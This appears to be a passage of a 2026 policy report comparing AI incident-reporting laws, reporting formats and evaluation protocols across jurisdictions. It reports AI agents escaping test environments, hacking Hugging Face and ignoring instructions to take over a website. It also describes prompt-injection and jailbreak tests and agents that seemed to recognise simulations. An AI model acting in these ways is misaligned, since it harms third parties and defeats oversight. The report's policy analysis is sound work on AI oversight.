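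According to Fischer and Presta, no such breakout has clearly met the definition in the three state laws. The main reason is that loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in at another company could count as the materialisation of a catastrophic risk only if the damage was enormous. The deception category also fits poorly when a model escapes its test environment without deceiving its developer.

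California's law therefore missed the kind of event that its drafters would probably have wanted reported. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the law's narrowness was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

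The EU's rules worked somewhat better. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI also sent the European Commission a report about an incident in May, in which thousands of its agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But the company filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

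Lawyers disagree about what the EU definition covers. Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face hack arguably fell outside the Act's own definition, since it caused no death, injury, infrastructure failure, rights violation or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. Herbosch and Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the hack, but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

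These cases are a good argument against making every jurisdiction use the same definition. The three states share a definition, so all of them would have missed the same events even if New York's and Illinois's laws had already been in force. The EU's broader wording brought at least some of these events to an authority's attention. If the EU had adopted California's definition for consistency, OpenAI would have had even less reason to report.

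### A theft of model weights in 2027

Suppose a large developer learns at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 that thieves have copied the weights of its newest model and used the model to attack a factory's control system, seriously injuring a worker. The developer has good evidence of both the theft and the attack. All three state laws cover the developer, which has also signed the EU's Code of Practice and sells the model in Europe.

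| Time limit | Due by | Recipient | What the developer sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Noon, 2 March | Police or another suitable authority | A warning, if the thieves could soon hurt someone else |
| 72 hours | Noon, 4 March | New York's office; Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General | A state incident report |
| 5 days | 6 March | EU AI Office | An initial report on the theft |
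| 15 days | 16 March | California's emergency office | A state incident report |
| 15 days | 16 March | EU AI Office | An initial report on the injury, unless the earlier one covered it |

The developer has to tell five bodies, as well as the police if there is still a danger. One call to the FBI might be enough for the 24-hour duties in all three states, because each state requires a report to an appropriate authority without naming one.

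All five bodies ask what happened and when. The three states also ask why it qualifies as a critical safety incident and, on their forms, whether it involved internal use of a model. The EU requires more in its initial report, which must identify the model, the harm and the victims, and describe the chain of events, the evidence of the model's role and the company's response. The states do not list the model's name among the required facts, although any useful account of the incident would include it.

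Writing the date and a short account five times is a nuisance that might take a lawyer an afternoon. A more serious problem is that the five bodies may end up with different accounts. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In California, a developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report" but does not have to. If the investigation finds in June that an employee helped the thieves, the developer will have to tell the AI Office, but California may still have the account from March.

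The gap is wider if the harm comes well after the theft. Suppose the developer discovers the theft on 1 March but nobody is hurt until 1 April. The AI Office must still have a report by 6 March. The states' reporting periods start only in April, because stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only once they have led to death or injury. California's 24-hour rule would not apply before then either, since it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk. For weeks, the AI Office would know that a dangerous model had been stolen, while the state emergency offices might not.

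Matching the deadlines would not fix this. If California cut its limit from 15 days to 72 hours, it would receive its report on 4 April instead of 16 April, still after the month in which a warning could have prevented the injury. For California to get that warning in time, it would have to change its definition, or the AI Office would have to pass its report on.

### The EU's separate duty for high-risk systems

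The EU's second incident duty, in Article 73 of the AI Act, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than to developers of general-purpose models. Providers must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. They generally have 15 days, but only 10 for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) reprints the article.

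The Article 73 duty was due to start in August 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 is in a different chapter from the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so someone could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But a duty on providers of high-risk systems has little practical effect before the classification rules apply, so providers can reasonably plan for the later dates.

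Article 73 also sensibly limits duplicate reporting. If a provider of an Annex III system already reports incidents under equivalent EU rules, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A similar rule applies to medical devices. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. National authorities must immediately tell the Commission about any serious incident.

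The Omnibus also reduces the number of authorities that receive incident reports. The AI Office becomes the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. It will also receive serious incident reports about these systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company that offers a high-risk system based on its own model could then report to one office instead of several national authorities.

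### The OECD's common framework

The OECD has tried to give authorities a common format before they each build their own. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) drew 88 candidate criteria, or items of information that a report might contain, from four existing resources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, its portal of product recalls and the independent AI Incident Database.

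They kept a criterion if it appeared in at least three of the four resources, which gave them ten. They then used their judgement to add 19 that covered something important the first ten had missed, such as who was submitting the report. They cut technical details most heavily, keeping only three of the 15 candidate criteria about the AI model and one of the ten about data.

Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

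1. a title;
2. a description of the incident;
3. how the AI system is related to it, for example as a direct cause or a contributing factor;
4. information about the person or organisation submitting the report;
5. supporting material;
6. severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster;
7. the type of harm, such as physical, psychological or economic.

The OECD makes the date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it optional. This makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, because a member of the public may not know which model a company's chatbot uses. But it is a poor minimum for authorities that want to match their records, because two reports could meet the OECD's requirements without giving an analyst any reliable way to tell whether they describe the same event.

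The framework's seven mandatory items also match the state laws poorly. California requires the date, which the OECD leaves optional, and asks about internal use, which has no field of its own in the OECD's list. A report with only the seven items would not satisfy California. Meeting California's requirements would not satisfy the framework either, because California does not require a separate severity rating. Perset and colleagues expect authorities to adjust the framework and say that authorities may make more criteria mandatory. For reports from developers, the four missing identifying facts are the obvious ones to add, because a developer should know them or be able to find them out.

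In November 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If every incident report named the countries affected, the Commission could answer part of the second question by searching its own records.

### ETSI's machine-readable version

In March 2026, the European standards organisation ETSI turned the OECD's list into a technical specification, TS 104 158. Part 1 describes a very small record for finding information about AI incidents. It has five mandatory fields: the version of the specification, the type of resource, its name, its address and a contact. The resource can be a database of incidents, a technical standard or another list of resources. Anyone can host such a list and copy other people's, so the system needs no central operator.

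ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) specifies a container, ETSI's term for a record of one incident. The container includes all 29 of the OECD's criteria and makes the same seven mandatory. It adds one mandatory field for the version of the format, so that software can still read old records after a revision. Where the OECD offers a list of answers, the container mostly does too, often with room for free text.

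Part 1 defines an identifier for AI incidents, but neither part gives the container a separate field for it. An organisation could write an incident number in the title or the additional information, but others would not know to look for it there.

The published format also needs correcting. Several lists lack commas, so a program that expects valid JSON, the data format ETSI uses, would reject it. The severity list includes "incident" twice and omits the OECD's "disaster", and the list of AI tasks omits content generation, which most frontier models do. These mistakes are easy to fix, but anyone who had loaded the format into a program would have noticed them. ETSI's example of a directory entry for its own repository still has a placeholder in the address.

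Adoption of the OECD's framework looks limited. The clearest sign of its influence is in the EU, where the Commission sought to align its approach to Article 73 with it. In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has, by ETSI's count, 25 tasks that include disclosing information about incidents, but it does not impose a common form. None of the three state laws requires the OECD's fields.

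### Shared numbers for software flaws

Computer security had a similar problem in the 1990s. Each maker of security scanners used its own names for software flaws, so a customer with two scanners could not easily tell whether the scanners had found two flaws or the same one. In 1999, MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, launched a list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known flaw its own number.

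In December 2021, for example, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a small piece of software inside a huge number of products. The flaw is listed as CVE-2021-44228, and a hospital could search for that number in its security scanner's results and its suppliers' notices to see which products needed an update. The scanner company and the suppliers had to use the same number, but they could use different formats and disagree about how severe the flaw was.

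The same approach would help with AI incidents. Suppose 20 incidents each lead to five reports, as in the example of the stolen weights. With shared incident numbers, a computer could group the 100 reports at once. Otherwise, an analyst might have to compare up to 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2) to find the duplicates. Shared numbers would also prevent double counting in public statistics. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year from 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). If New York and Illinois published totals too, anyone adding the three could count one incident three times.

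A useful AI incident record would need an incident number and the exact version of the model, so that analysts could find other incidents involving that version. A CVE number would not be enough on its own because it identifies a flaw rather than an event, and a weakness in a model may cause a dozen incidents or be one of several behind a single incident. The record could add a CVE number if the incident also involved an ordinary software flaw.

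The CVE programme showed the risk of relying on one organisation to issue the numbers. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that its government contract would expire the next day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. If it had lapsed, existing CVE numbers would have remained usable, but security teams could have lost the main source of new ones. Rival organisations might then have given the same flaw different numbers, which was the problem CVE had solved.

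Other organisations responded by building alternatives. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, launched the Global CVE system, which ETSI used as the model for its directory. In this system, approved organisations issue numbers independently, and each number begins with its issuer's code, so two organisations cannot accidentally issue the same number. The code 0 is reserved for the original programme, so CVE-2021-44228 becomes GCVE-0-2021-44228. Converting existing numbers takes almost no work, so long-time CVE users do not have to start again.

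AI developers could all create incident numbers in the same way, using a company code, the year and a running count. The developer would put the number on every report about the incident, much as drug companies put one case number on their reports of a side effect. Some duplicates would still get through, since Hugging Face and OpenAI could each have created a number for the July hack. Authorities would therefore also need a way to record that two numbers refer to the same event, but that is much less work than comparing every report with every other.

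### Overlapping cyber reporting duties

Efforts to simplify reporting duties have been less successful in computer security. In 2022, Congress told the US Department of Homeland Security to lead a council that would coordinate federal rules on reporting cyber incidents. In 2023, the council reported that 22 federal agencies ran 45 reporting requirements already in force and that agencies had proposed seven more. The requirements differed in what counted as an incident, when the reporting period started and what the company had to disclose.

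The council recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, model deadlines and a model form, which agencies could adopt where their legal powers allowed. It did not propose replacing all the existing rules with one law. It also suggested exploring a single portal. A bank regulator could still ask about payments and an energy regulator about power stations, while both used the same fields for the date, the company and the type of attack.

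The law that created the council also required CISA to make operators of critical infrastructure report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing them. The law lets a company skip the report to CISA if it has sent substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time, but the two agencies must first have agreed to share that information, even though they belong to the same government.

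The EU has a similar overlap. A cyberattack on a bank can trigger reporting duties under the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), under NIS2 (a cybersecurity directive) and under DORA (a law on the digital resilience of financial firms). SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* describes the Commission's proposal for a single entry point where companies could meet these duties. The authorities receiving the reports could still keep their separate powers.

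These efforts suggest that AI authorities should agree on a form soon, while there are still few AI reporting duties and most are new or have not taken effect. Perset and colleagues also warn that aligning the duties later would be costly. Changing a form takes little work in itself, but the 45 American requirements show how many agencies may have to agree if authorities wait.

### Reasons for different triggers and recipients

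Jurisdictions can share a reporting form even if they define incidents differently, as long as the form records which legal definition each event met. Suppose the EU receives 200 reports in a year and California receives ten. If each report includes the definition met, an analyst can compare California's ten with the EU incidents that would also have qualified in California. Without that information, the difference in totals might reflect the law, the number of incidents or how willing companies are to report them.

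Under a definition as broad as the EU's, a company might report everything to protect itself from fines, and an office with a few staff could miss a serious incident among hundreds of trivial ones. But California's narrower definition excludes some serious incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's systems. A better way to limit the work is to ask for a very short first notice and request a full report only for the incidents that matter. Jurisdictions could then set different thresholds for requesting a full report and learn which events were worth investigating.

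Uniform deadlines matter less than uniform definitions, since a developer can meet the shortest deadline everywhere. The main conflict is between speed and accuracy. Article 73 handles this well by letting companies submit an incomplete report and finish it later. Other jurisdictions could allow the same without adopting its deadlines.

Incident reports often need to go to different recipients because recipients use the information differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, 2025) uses case studies of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to identify seven design choices, including the purpose of the system, who sends and receives the reports, whether near misses count, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report is made. An important difference between recipients is whether they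 also regulate the industry.

Aviation shows why incident reports need more than one recipient. American pilots can report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before adding reports to its public database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise a pilot for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. If pilots could report only to the regulator, they would have a good reason to keep quiet about mistakes that nobody else had noticed. But NASA cannot ground an unsafe aircraft, so it would also be a poor sole recipient.

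AI reporting needs a similar mix. The police can look for thieves, an emergency office can warn hospitals, and the AI Office can demand information from a developer and fine it. California's portal also accepts reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so the state may learn of incidents that a developer has missed or withheld. Merging these recipients would save the developer a little work but could leave an authority without information it needs. A shared portal that forwards each report to the right bodies would save nearly as much work.

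Agencies would need legal permission to share reports through such a portal. SB 53 lets California's emergency office and Attorney General pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing a report. It is unclear whether "state agencies" includes those of New York or Illinois. The law does not mention foreign governments, so California and the EU could adopt the same form and still be unable to exchange reports. Changing the clause on sharing might do more for cooperation than anything in the OECD's list.

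### When a report should cross a border

Authorities would not want to send every report abroad, so they would need escalation criteria, or rules for which incidents other countries must hear about. Public health has a well-tested model in the International Health Regulations of 2005, under which a government asks four questions about an outbreak or similar event. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment.

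AI authorities could adapt the first three questions. The theft of a frontier model's weights would qualify even before anyone was hurt, since it is unusual and thieves can use the weights anywhere. The Hugging Face hack would probably qualify too, because the platform has users worldwide and few people expected a model to break into it. A chatbot giving one patient bad advice would not qualify unless the same fault was likely to affect patients elsewhere. All countries can use these criteria even if they define incidents differently, because the criteria apply only after an authority has learned of an incident.

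The criteria would need to be simple enough for an official to apply at night with incomplete information. A rule based on the final cost of the damage, like the $1 billion in the American definition, would be unsuitable because nobody knows that cost on the first day. The public health questions are about risks, so an official can answer them early. Some false alarms are likely, but an unnecessary warning usually takes other authorities only a few hours to handle.

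Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face hack are often international and likely to recur, Uuk reports. The EU is raising AI governance in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Any of these could agree on criteria without first agreeing on a definition of a serious incident.

Escalation criteria also work only if someone tells an authority about the incident. The health regulations therefore let the WHO act on information from other sources, including news reports, and ask the government concerned to verify it. AI authorities would benefit from a similar power. Google told the public about the Gemini hacks only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

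## Evaluation protocols

Because incident reports reach authorities after something has gone wrong, governments also want to know beforehand whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power station's computers. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). But two laboratories can ask the same model the same questions and get different scores, because each has to make dozens of small choices about how to run the test.

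### What a protocol fixes

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an evaluation protocol as the full set of procedures that testers follow. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU.

| Element | What testers have to settle | How it can change the result |
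|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which release, from which provider, with or without safeguards | Some providers serve compressed copies that perform worse |
| Prompts | The wording of the instructions and any worked examples | A model may misread one wording and understand another |
| Tools | What the model can use, such as a web browser | A model with internet access may look up the answers |
| Attempts | How many tries at each task, and whether one success is enough | More tries make a success more likely |
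| Computing budget | How much text the model can produce while working | A low limit can stop a model before it finishes |
| Scoring | Who or what grades the answers, and by what criteria | Graders disagree about partly correct or partly harmful answers |
| Pass mark | The score that has consequences, such as a duty to add safeguards | Near the limit, a difference of a few points changes the outcome |

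Two scores for the same model may not be comparable if one was measured with safeguards and the other without. Suppose a model refuses every question about nerve agents, so it scores 0% with its safeguards on, but 80% without them. The first score measures what an ordinary user can get from the model, and the second measures what someone could get by stealing the weights and removing the safeguards. Authorities test both kinds of model. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test their models before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that the developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. An authority that tested only the public version could not compare its score with CAISI's score for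 one of these versions.

### One attempt or ten

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 hacking tasks in a single attempt, and a law requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than half of them. If the protocol allows one attempt per task, the model solves about ten tasks and falls well below the limit. Another protocol might allow ten attempts per task and count the task as solved if at least one succeeds, a measure called pass@10. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the model solves about 65 tasks and exceeds the limit, although neither tester has made a mistake.

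This calculation assumes that the model has the same chance of solving every task and that one attempt does not affect the next. A different model might solve the same 10 of 100 tasks every time and never solve the rest, so it would score 10% however many attempts it had. If a laboratory publishes only a pass@10 score of 65%, the model's single-attempt success rate could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 65%. Converting one score into the other requires a record of the separate attempts.

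How many attempts a test should give a model depends on what the authority wants to know. A hacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so a test with a single attempt understates the danger. A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions needs it to be right every time. If the model is right in 90% of single attempts, it will get ten in a row right only 35% of the time. Researchers at Princeton University argued to NIST in March 2026 that testers should measure reliability as well as accuracy.

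### Three institutes test one model

NAAIMES, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has run three joint exercises to find out how much the choice of protocol matters. The models tested are now far behind the frontier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the testing problems remain.

For the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the results. The institutes used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. They knew some were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones, but they wanted to compare their methods rather than learn anything new about Llama.

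One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Singapore still measured 89.9% accuracy, compared with 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. After sharing their code and reading one another's records, the teams traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way their software picked out its final answer. When they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which means that more than half of the errors it had first counted came from the testing setup.

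The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers are not in the text. This time the institutes deliberately used different prompts.

| Institute | Prompt | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions and four examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

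If the limit had been 80, only the American institute would have found that the model exceeded it. Correcting the code could not resolve this disagreement, because each of the three scores was accurate for its prompt. The institutes found it more informative to report the range of scores across prompts.

The American team ran a third benchmark, MMMLU, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have contributed to the gap.

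### Automated graders in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, and the network published the results in February 2025. The exercise tested whether the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 worked equally well in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Specialists from the member institutes prepared 6,000 translated prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards through prompting.

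In Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), one AI model graded another's answers, and people fluent in each language then checked the grades. The automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, apart from some outliers in categories such as privacy. However, the human reviewers disagreed with a number of the automated grades, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

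Using the same grading software everywhere does not guarantee a uniform measure, because the software may work better in some languages than in others. People grading in the same language also disagreed with one another despite detailed guides, and the institutes concluded that they needed more specific grading criteria.

The exercise also included hacking tests of Mistral Large. Having learned from the first exercise, the institutes agreed on the prompts before they started. The UK ran ten attempts per task, each limited to 100 messages. Reviewing the results took less time than in November because nobody had to work out why the setups differed.

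### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email to carry out tasks in several steps. Every member of the network except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages.

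Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. Other tasks were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The agent failed if it followed the instruction. A few tasks involved a less obvious risk, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

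| Model | Lowest pass rate in any language | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 33% | 57% | 46% |
| B (smaller, open) | 14% | 35% | 23% |

The pass rate in English was about 40% for the two models combined, slightly higher than in the other languages overall. But only Model A did better in English, and no language was consistently safer across the kinds of task. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small gaps between languages may be due to chance. Each model also did the tasks only once in each language.

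A low pass rate did not always mean that an agent was dangerous, because the scoring rules also failed agents for refusing innocent requests and, in some tasks, for being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A more competent model could therefore have scored higher without being more careful about fraud.

Two other AI models served as judges, and people graded the same results. One judge disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, although both were stricter in Mandarin. In one case, the judges classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. A judge that disagreed with people on 23% of tasks, and was always the more lenient one, would raise a pass rate of 46% to 69%. The human grades were also an imperfect standard,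 since the graders disagreed about questions such as whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

In a separate group of hacking tests, the British, Australian and EU teams gave two open models ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, then varied the settings. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's accuracy but barely affected the other's. A protocol that required a high temperature for every model would therefore have put one at a disadvantage. The token limit could also become too low for later models that make better use of long attempts.

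### The 2026 guidance

The network took its present name in December 2025 and made the UK its coordinator, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. In February 2026, it reported that its members agreed testers should state their purpose in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the members did not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be.

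The NAAIMES network completed its first best-practice document in July. The network recommends that testers who want to compare models always use the same scoring criteria and graders, though prompts and other settings need not always match. To find out what each model can do at its best, testers should adapt the prompts to the model, because a prompt that suits one model may lower another's performance.

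Adapting prompts can inflate scores, because a tester who tries 50 prompts on the same questions and reports the best score is partly reporting luck. The document therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups. Testers use a few questions to get started and typically 70 to 80% to improve the prompts. They keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score and do not look at them beforehand.

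The NAAIMES guidance builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. Neither document settles how to test for the most serious risks. The NAAIMES guidance does not cover in detail agents, attempts to break safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

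### Arguments over a uniform test

If every authority used the same test and protocol, a developer could run it once and send the results everywhere. Authorities could also see whether this year's models were more dangerous than last year's, and a small country could use the test without designing its own. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, which began in July 2026, offers some of these benefits by letting developers volunteer their models for tests with common data and scoring. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so the programme does not yet provide a common test of dangerous abilities.

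One objection to a uniform test is that developers can train their models for it, even by accident. Once a test's questions are online, they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then repeat the answers without having the ability the test is meant to measure. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that NIST keeps its test data secret for this reason. Secrecy helps, but if forty authorities shared one secret test, a leak from any of them would make the test unreliable for all of them.

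Tests also go out of date. By the first joint exercise, Llama already scored about 96% on GSM8K, which left almost no room to measure improvement.

The strongest reason to vary evaluation protocols is that any test will miss some dangers, and several tests with unrelated weaknesses are less likely to all miss the same one. Using several tests also produces more false alarms. If three tests each independently flag 5% of safe models by mistake, about 14% of safe models will fail at least one.

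Different tests may still share weaknesses. In the third exercise, the institutes had few public benchmarks for agents to choose from, so they adapted tasks from seven, and Kenya wrote some new ones. If several authorities built their tests from the same seven sources, those tests would be more likely to share blind spots. Some agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation, and one created false personal data while warning that people should use such simulations responsibly. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would probably recognise one famous test more easily than several unfamiliar ones.

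### Common records and reference tests

Authorities can get many of the benefits of a uniform test by recording results in the same way. *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a standard summary for test reports that would state the model version, the evaluators' access, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then judge whether a European test met its needs, even if it would have chosen a different test.

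The summary would need to include the result of each attempt, given the problem with pass@10 scores. It should also show the uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED), by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may be no better. If one country's limit were 80% and another's 85%, this result would not show clearly whether the model was above or below either limit.

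Some settings are too dangerous to publish, such as the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. ISED suggests giving the public a general description and sharing sensitive details only with the developer or trusted government bodies. It also warns that very rigid reporting rules could encourage developers to game them. A short required list with room for additions, like the regional module in drug applications, would reduce that risk.

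Disclosing how a test was run does not fix a poor test. If a laboratory used a weak prompt, readers of its report can see the prompt but not the score a better one would have produced. A few common reference tests would help reveal such problems. Singapore found the fault in its GSM8K setup because two other institutes had run the same benchmark. If each institute had chosen its own mathematics test, a score of 89.9% might have looked reasonable.

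A reference test for finding faults in a laboratory's evaluations can be easy and public, because it is not meant to measure the model. Even if Llama had memorised some GSM8K answers, software that misread those answers would still have produced a low score. To check whether a laboratory can get a model to perform as well as it can on hard tasks, authorities would also need a harder, secret test, which they would have to replace regularly.

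Containment is a better candidate for a common minimum than the choice of test. The Hugging Face hack began during an evaluation, so a careless test in one country can harm companies in another. NAAIMES already recommends turning off internet access unless a test needs it and isolating the test environment carefully. Every authority could require these two precautions and still choose its own hacking tasks.

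### What evaluators can see

Two laboratories using the same protocol may reach different conclusions if one has more access to the model. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, addresses this by requiring developers that sign it to give their evaluation teams adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must also have enough computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

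Signatories must normally use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff, and must give the external evaluators adequate access. They may not store or analyse those evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test. A signatory can do without external evaluators if its model is similar to one already accepted as safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter in practice, since Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin.

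The Code requires test results to be accurate, relevant to real conditions and reproducible, and testers must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the likely attackers would. This sets a common level of quality without making any particular test compulsory. Unlike Illinois's compliance audits, these requirements concern tests of the model itself. However, words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave developers and evaluators much room to disagree.

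Government institutes' access to models can also depend on politics. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It reversed that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). While such a request is in force, an institute has to test the model after release or rely on someone else's results.

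### Accepting another authority's results

No authority appears to have agreed to accept another's AI test results in place of its own. The joint exercises did not attempt this, and the network said the second should not be taken as a judgement on whether any model was safe to release. In February 2026, Christoph wrote that a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore could not easily reuse an evaluation report prepared for the EU's AI Office, because the authorities had not agreed on standards for evaluation methods.

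*Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) suggests that the EU and the UK align their methods for measuring risk so that each can recognise the other's measurements. In October 2026, the UK and Canada agreed to share information about frontier models and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Coordinated testing could save work, but neither country has promised to be bound by the other's findings.

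Since 1981, OECD countries have accepted one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. Each country still decides whether to allow the chemical. The arrangement depends on detailed common methods and on government inspections of laboratories. AI has the beginnings of common methods but no comparable system of inspection.

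AI authorities could start by accepting each other's measurements while setting their own limits. Suppose the British institute finds that a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks. Japan could accept that figure without repeating the test and still require extra safeguards at 25%, even if Britain required them only at 40%. Both would have to agree that the tasks were relevant and that the institute had run them competently. A common record and a reference test would help them check this.

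They would also need a rule for updates, because developers often change a model after release. They could start from the EU Code's exception for similar models, which covers a model if it scores no higher than an accepted model on relevant short benchmarks, creates no materially different risk scenario, and has no known change likely to make it materially more dangerous. Japan could keep relying on the British result as long as an updated model met those conditions, and ask for a new test if it stopped meeting them.

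## Watermarks and labels on AI-generated content

Several governments require companies to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and sometimes text. A company can use a visible label, signed metadata or a hidden watermark, and people often mix these up. *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On* (Giardini, Fischer and Fritz, 2024) uses "watermarking" for rules that require a visible label, while engineers usually mean an invisible pattern. The difference matters for standards because people read labels, whereas software reads metadata and watermarks.

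### Labels, metadata and watermarks

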